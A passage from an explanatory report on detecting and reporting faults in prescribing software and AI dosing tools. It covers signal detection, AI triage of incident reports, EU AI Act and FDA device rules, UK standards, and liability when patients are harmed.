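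Large searches also produce false alarms. Comparing 200 software products on 100 pairs of drug and outcome gives 20,000 comparisons, of which about 27 would exceed a limit of three standard deviations by chance. Hospitals also differ in how sick their patients are, so a cancer centre may have more bleeding than a small community hospital even if its software has no fault. Comparing each hospital with its own past, before and after an update, removes much of that difference.

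### Using AI to sort reports

A language model could read far more reports than a safety team. It could extract the software's name, the dose ordered and the dose given, then group reports that describe the same mistake in different words. Such grouping might have connected "the label left off the slow-release letters" with "patient got the ordinary tablet again".

Only flagging reports that seem to involve software would be less useful. If 60 of 6 million reports describe one fault, a model that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will return 54 relevant reports and about 60,000 irrelevant ones. Grouping the reports would make the 54 noticeable. A model still cannot recover a version number that nobody wrote down, and it may invent a plausible one. Staff would need to check a sample of its entries against the original reports, including some reports it had rejected.

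Sorting reports by severity could also hide the best evidence of a software fault, though regulators understandably want to read about deaths first. Only eight of Pennsylvania's 889 reports involved harm, so a model that ranked harmless errors last would put 99% of the reports at the bottom of the queue.

FDA describes AI tools in AEMS that redact and digitise reports. These tools can make reports available faster, but they do not establish whether software caused an error. If analysts later use a model to look for faults, they will need to keep the details that connect reports from different hospitals, even if the public version must omit them.

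### Has pharmacovigilance found a software fault first?

No documented fault in prescribing software appears to have been discovered first through an analysis of drug reports. At the VA, staff questioned a false warning. TPP identified the mapping errors in SystmOne, and Adam Wright came across the missing thyroid reminder during a demonstration. ICU Medical found the missing alerts in its pumps through internal testing. Organisations do not always publish how they discovered a fault, as with the extra digits in South Australia, so there may be cases unknown to outsiders.

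The closest example is a manufacturing fault in a physical device, Abbott's glucose sensors. Users told Abbott that the sensors were reading too low, and the company says it learned of the fault through monitoring its products. Those users knew which product had given the reading and could check it with a drop of blood. A patient who receives the wrong tablet because of a faulty code mapping usually can't trace the error to the software or check that the tablet is correct.

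Investigating one incident in depth can achieve more than counting thousands of reports. After HSIB traced how Felicity, a small child, received ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner, the MHRA began working with the manufacturers of prescribing systems and asked hospitals to report similar errors. These actions didn't require a statistical signal, but someone had to recognise that the dose was wrong for a child her size.

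## Who is required to watch for these faults and report them?

The law often lets the person who notices a software fault decide whether to report it. Suppose an AI tool recommends doses of apixaban, a blood thinner. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day, but many frail older patients should take 2.5 mg. A vendor update accidentally removes this reduction, doubling the recommended dose for those patients. A hospital installs the update, doctors accept the recommendations, and pharmacists dispense the tablets because 5 mg is an ordinary dose. Ten weeks later, a pharmacist notices the pattern, but as far as anyone knows, no patient has bled.

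The duties of the vendor, hospital, doctor and pharmacist depend mainly on the country and on whether its law treats the tool as a medical device.

### Two sets of rules in the European Union

EU medical device law requires manufacturers to manage a product's risks as long as people use it. The AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. MDCG (2025), guidance endorsed by representatives of all EU governments, explains that AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a law firm's analysis, notes this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, including clinical decision support. The apixaban tool would almost certainly be high-risk.

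The high-risk duties have not started yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and most other regulated products. They start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for a separate list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification. From August 2028, the duties in the apixaban example would be roughly as follows.

| | Before the update goes live | While the tool is in use | After someone finds the fault |
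|---|---|---|---|
| **Vendor** | Control risks, test the tool, and build in logs and a means of human oversight | Monitor how the tool performs | Report serious incidents and safety corrections |
| **Hospital** | Give trained staff the authority to oversee the tool | Monitor it as instructed and keep its logs | Inform the vendor and the regulator, and suspend use |
| **Doctor** | No separate duty under the AI Act | Use professional judgement on each prescription | Follow national and professional rules |
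| **Pharmacist** | No separate duty under the AI Act | Question a dose that looks wrong | Follow national and professional rules |

The AI Act puts the duties of a "deployer" on the organisation that uses the tool, so the doctors and pharmacists it employs do not have these duties themselves. A doctor who buys the tool for a private practice would be a deployer.

If a tool reaches the market before 2 August 2028, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The vendor in the example didn't intend to change the design, so lawyers could disagree about whether such a faulty update would bring an older tool under the rules.

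The Act also covers only some software. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires that the system "infers" how to produce its output. A fixed rule like the Brigham's amiodarone reminder may therefore fall outside the Act, even if device law covers it.

### Logs, oversight and monitoring

The vendor of a high-risk medical device must build in automatic logging. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the tool's purpose requires it. Six months is enough for a fault found after ten weeks, but the VA's wrong identifiers went unnoticed for 29 months. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the first 23 months of logs about such a fault, including any record of how it began.

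The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This gives someone the power to stop the tool but does not ensure they will notice a wrong dose. Even physicians trained to evaluate AI did worse when its advice contained errors.

A weekly count of 2.5 mg recommendations could reveal the apixaban fault quickly, because it might fall from 30 to none. But the Act requires hospitals to monitor a tool based on the vendor's instructions. If those instructions don't include such a count, a hospital could follow them and still miss the fault.

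### When the hospital and vendor must report

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to outcomes such as death or serious harm to someone's health. The Act has no reporting duty for lesser incidents, as the European Commission (2025) confirms in draft guidance. The Act might therefore not require anyone to report a doubled dose that caused no known harm.

Two other provisions largely close that gap for medical devices. If a hospital has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk, Article 26 requires it to inform the vendor or distributor and the regulator without undue delay and to suspend use, even if nobody has been harmed. After a serious incident, the hospital must inform the vendor immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

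The vendor's main reporting duty comes from device law. In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) covers the reporting of serious incidents, including injuries and deaths, and of corrective actions taken for safety. A serious incident includes one that might have led to death or a serious decline in health, so a doubled dose of a blood thinner could easily qualify before any patient bleeds. For medical devices, *Article 73* of the AI Act limits serious-incident reports under that Act to breaches of fundamental rights. A vendor might have to make such a report if its tool gave wrong doses mainly to one ethnic group.

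These duties still depend on somebody recognising the fault. For ten weeks, neither the vendor nor the hospital had any reason to suspect one, so the duty to report had not begun.

The rules may change again before 2028. The European Parliament proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law, but the July amendment made that change only for machinery. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make a similar change for medical devices. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which of the AI Act's requirements it can limit because device law already provides equal protection. It can limit the vendor's duties on logging and on designing for human oversight, but not the hospital's duties in Article 26.

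### What the FDA treats as a device

In the United States, much prescribing software is not legally a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January, sets out four conditions from a 2016 law. Software is not a device if it meets all of them:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
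2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or a published guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Small differences between products can decide which side of the line they fall on.

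| Not a device, or the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Device |
|---|---|
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | Assesses the risk of digoxin poisoning and indicates when to give the antidote |
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease | Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |
| Ranks cancer drugs and provides the full studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without providing the full studies |
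| Warns a doctor that two drugs interact | Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a person with diabetes |

The examples assume that the software in the left-hand column also meets the remaining conditions. The apixaban tool would probably belong in that column if it shows its reasoning. Software that recommends one specific dose normally fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate.

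The fourth condition matters because a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation may notice that it is wrong. Suppose a tool recommends 5 mg twice a day for a patient who is 84 and weighs 55 kg, but the drug's label calls for a lower dose in a patient that old and light. If the screen shows the patient's age and weight and quotes the label, the doctor can see the contradiction. Otherwise, the doctor would have to look up the rule and check the patient's details separately.

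To meet the condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and tell the user when patient data are missing or corrupted. The agency considers time-critical decisions unsuitable because the professional is unlikely to have time to review them properly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical, so developers may have to guess.

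This test is sensible for advice that appears on a screen, but it works badly for silent failures. When an interaction warning or a reminder fails to appear, the doctor has no recommendation whose basis they could review. The FDA acknowledges the danger of missing prompts, yet it lists drug interaction warnings and reminders for tests among the functions that can fall outside device rules. The faults at the VA and the Brigham involved these kinds of software.

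The classification also determines who has to report the fault. If the apixaban tool is a device, federal rules require its manufacturer to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. A hospital must report deaths and serious injuries involving a device, but it can choose whether to report a malfunction that harmed nobody. If the tool is not a device, neither the manufacturer nor the hospital has these duties.

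### AI that prescribes

An AI system that renews a prescription by itself does not qualify for the exclusion for decision support, because no health professional reviews the basis for its decision. The FDA also treats software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. So software like Doctronic's seems, in principle, to fall under federal device law. Utah could waive its own licensing rules for the company's pilot, but not federal law.

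It is less clear what the FDA would require in practice. The agency chooses not to enforce device rules for some lower-risk software, and its guidance covers tools for professionals. Covington criticises the lack of guidance on patient-facing decision support and on AI. A company planning to let an AI prescribe therefore cannot learn from this guidance what evidence it would need.

### The United Kingdom

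Great Britain has its own medical device regulations and no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Manufacturers must report serious incidents involving their devices to the MHRA, but Yellow Card reporting is voluntary for doctors and pharmacists. The MHRA considers hospital prescribing systems likely to be medical devices, so the vendor of the apixaban tool would probably have to report the fault.

England also has clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a record of possible hazards and the measures that control them. Before installing the update, the hospital should therefore have considered whether it could change a dose. This requirement is a useful addition to device law because it applies before anything goes wrong.

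### Who is liable when a patient is harmed?

If one of the patients on apixaban bled and sued, a court would have to decide who pays. Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, analyses a similar question under Australian law, using a hypothetical fault in a fixed rule. A patient who has had a heart attack is taking a medicine that acts as both an alpha blocker and a beta blocker. The software's drug database lists such medicines separately from ordinary beta blockers, but an engineer assumed that they would appear in both lists. The software therefore recommends a second beta blocker, the doctor prescribes it, and the patient dies of an overdose three days after going home.

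| Claim | Likely result, according to Prictor | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient's estate against the doctor, for negligence** | Likely to succeed | Few for the estate, since relying on the software is a weak defence |
| **Estate against the developer, for negligence** | Unlikely to succeed | No established duty of care to the patient |
| **Estate against the developer, for a defective product** | Clearest route to the developer | Proving that the defect caused the death |
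| **Doctor against the developer, under contract or consumer law** | Doctor's best claim | Contract terms may limit compensation |

The doctor would probably lose a negligence claim because the software only supports decisions, and the patient's medication record would have shown the existing beta blocker. A doctor can defend such a claim by showing that respected colleagues accept the same practice, but Prictor thinks they would be unlikely to testify that relying completely on the software is competent care.

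The developer could argue that it expected the doctor to catch any mistake. Under the case law, the developer must reasonably have expected someone else's inspection of the product to protect the patient, and a mere opportunity to inspect it is not enough. Prictor thinks this defence would probably fail in the hypothetical case because the developer gave no suitable warning. A warning not to rely solely on the software would therefore help the developer in court, but it would not correct the fault.

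These are predictions, because Prictor found no reported Australian case on whether a software developer owes its users a duty of care. The article doesn't cover the hospital's liability, which could matter greatly if the hospital chose the software and required doctors to use it.

Australia's device regulator also emphasises the clinician's role. Since 2021 it has exempted much decision-support software from registration if the software supports a professional's judgement without replacing it. Developers must still notify the regulator of the software, meet basic safety principles and report adverse events. But the regulator does not routinely investigate isolated incidents that are unlikely to cause injury, and the first report of a systematic error can easily look like an isolated incident.

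### Should the clinician be responsible?

Clinicians can reasonably be held responsible for the advice they accept from software because they can examine the patient, ask about other medicines and reject a recommendation that doesn't fit. If responsibility moved entirely to the developer, clinicians would have less reason to check it. Patients would also lose a familiar route to compensation and might have to prove a fault in software they have never seen. Prictor argues that it would be inappropriate to remove the duty of reasonable care from one part of a doctor's work because a computer was involved.

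The objection is that clinicians cannot inspect the code or test an update before it reaches them, and may not even know that an update has taken place. Hospitals encourage doctors to use these systems because they reduce errors overall, but the law expects doctors to be ready for the systems to be wrong. Prictor accepts the current legal position but calls for closer regulation and a fairer division of liability.

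The apixaban example supports giving the vendor more of the responsibility. Suppose the update doubles the dose for 5,000 patients across many hospitals, and their doctors catch 60% of the mistakes. The other 2,000 patients get the wrong dose, and each of their doctors could face a claim. The vendor could have found the fault before release by testing one fictitious patient aged 84 who weighs 55 kg. Liability best encourages care when it falls on whoever can most easily prevent the harm, which here is clearly the vendor.

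The answer may differ for other faults. If a patient has told the doctor about a recent bleed that is not in the record, only the doctor can connect it with the dose. It would therefore make more sense to hold each party liable for the errors it could reasonably have prevented than to hold the same one liable in every case.

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Another person's contributing mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the patient, so a vendor could not avoid paying merely because a doctor accepted the wrong dose. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, which partly answers the objection that outsiders cannot inspect the software. The patient must still prove the harm, and the directive does not remove a doctor's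 liability for negligence.

Making the clinician responsible protects nobody when no doctor is involved in the decision. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for its system. A court might not enforce such a term after a serious injury, but a patient who reads it could reasonably conclude that there is nobody to sue.

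### Faults that nobody has to report

The largest gap in US reporting requirements is software that device rules do not cover. If the developer of such an interaction checker finds that it has stopped working, device law does not require the developer to tell the FDA, however many patients the fault affected. Hospitals may have duties under state law or their own policies, but policies are not always followed. The VA had a policy on disclosure and still did not tell patients promptly.

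The EU has a similar gap for tools that hospitals build for themselves. MDCG's guidance does not class software as high-risk if a hospital makes and uses it under device law's in-house exemption, so the AI Act's logging and monitoring duties would not apply. Such a tool usually affects fewer patients than a commercial product, but in a large hospital group it could still repeat a wrong dose thousands of times.

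A contract could also forbid a hospital to discuss a product's defects, which could keep a fault from becoming known. The 21st Century Cures Act, the American law that excluded some decision support from device rules, also bars developers of federally certified record systems from restricting users' communication about matters such as usability, security and their experience with the software. This should allow a hospital to warn others about a dangerous fault in its record system. But a company that sells a separate AI tool might not need that certification, so a hospital should check the contract before it buys one.
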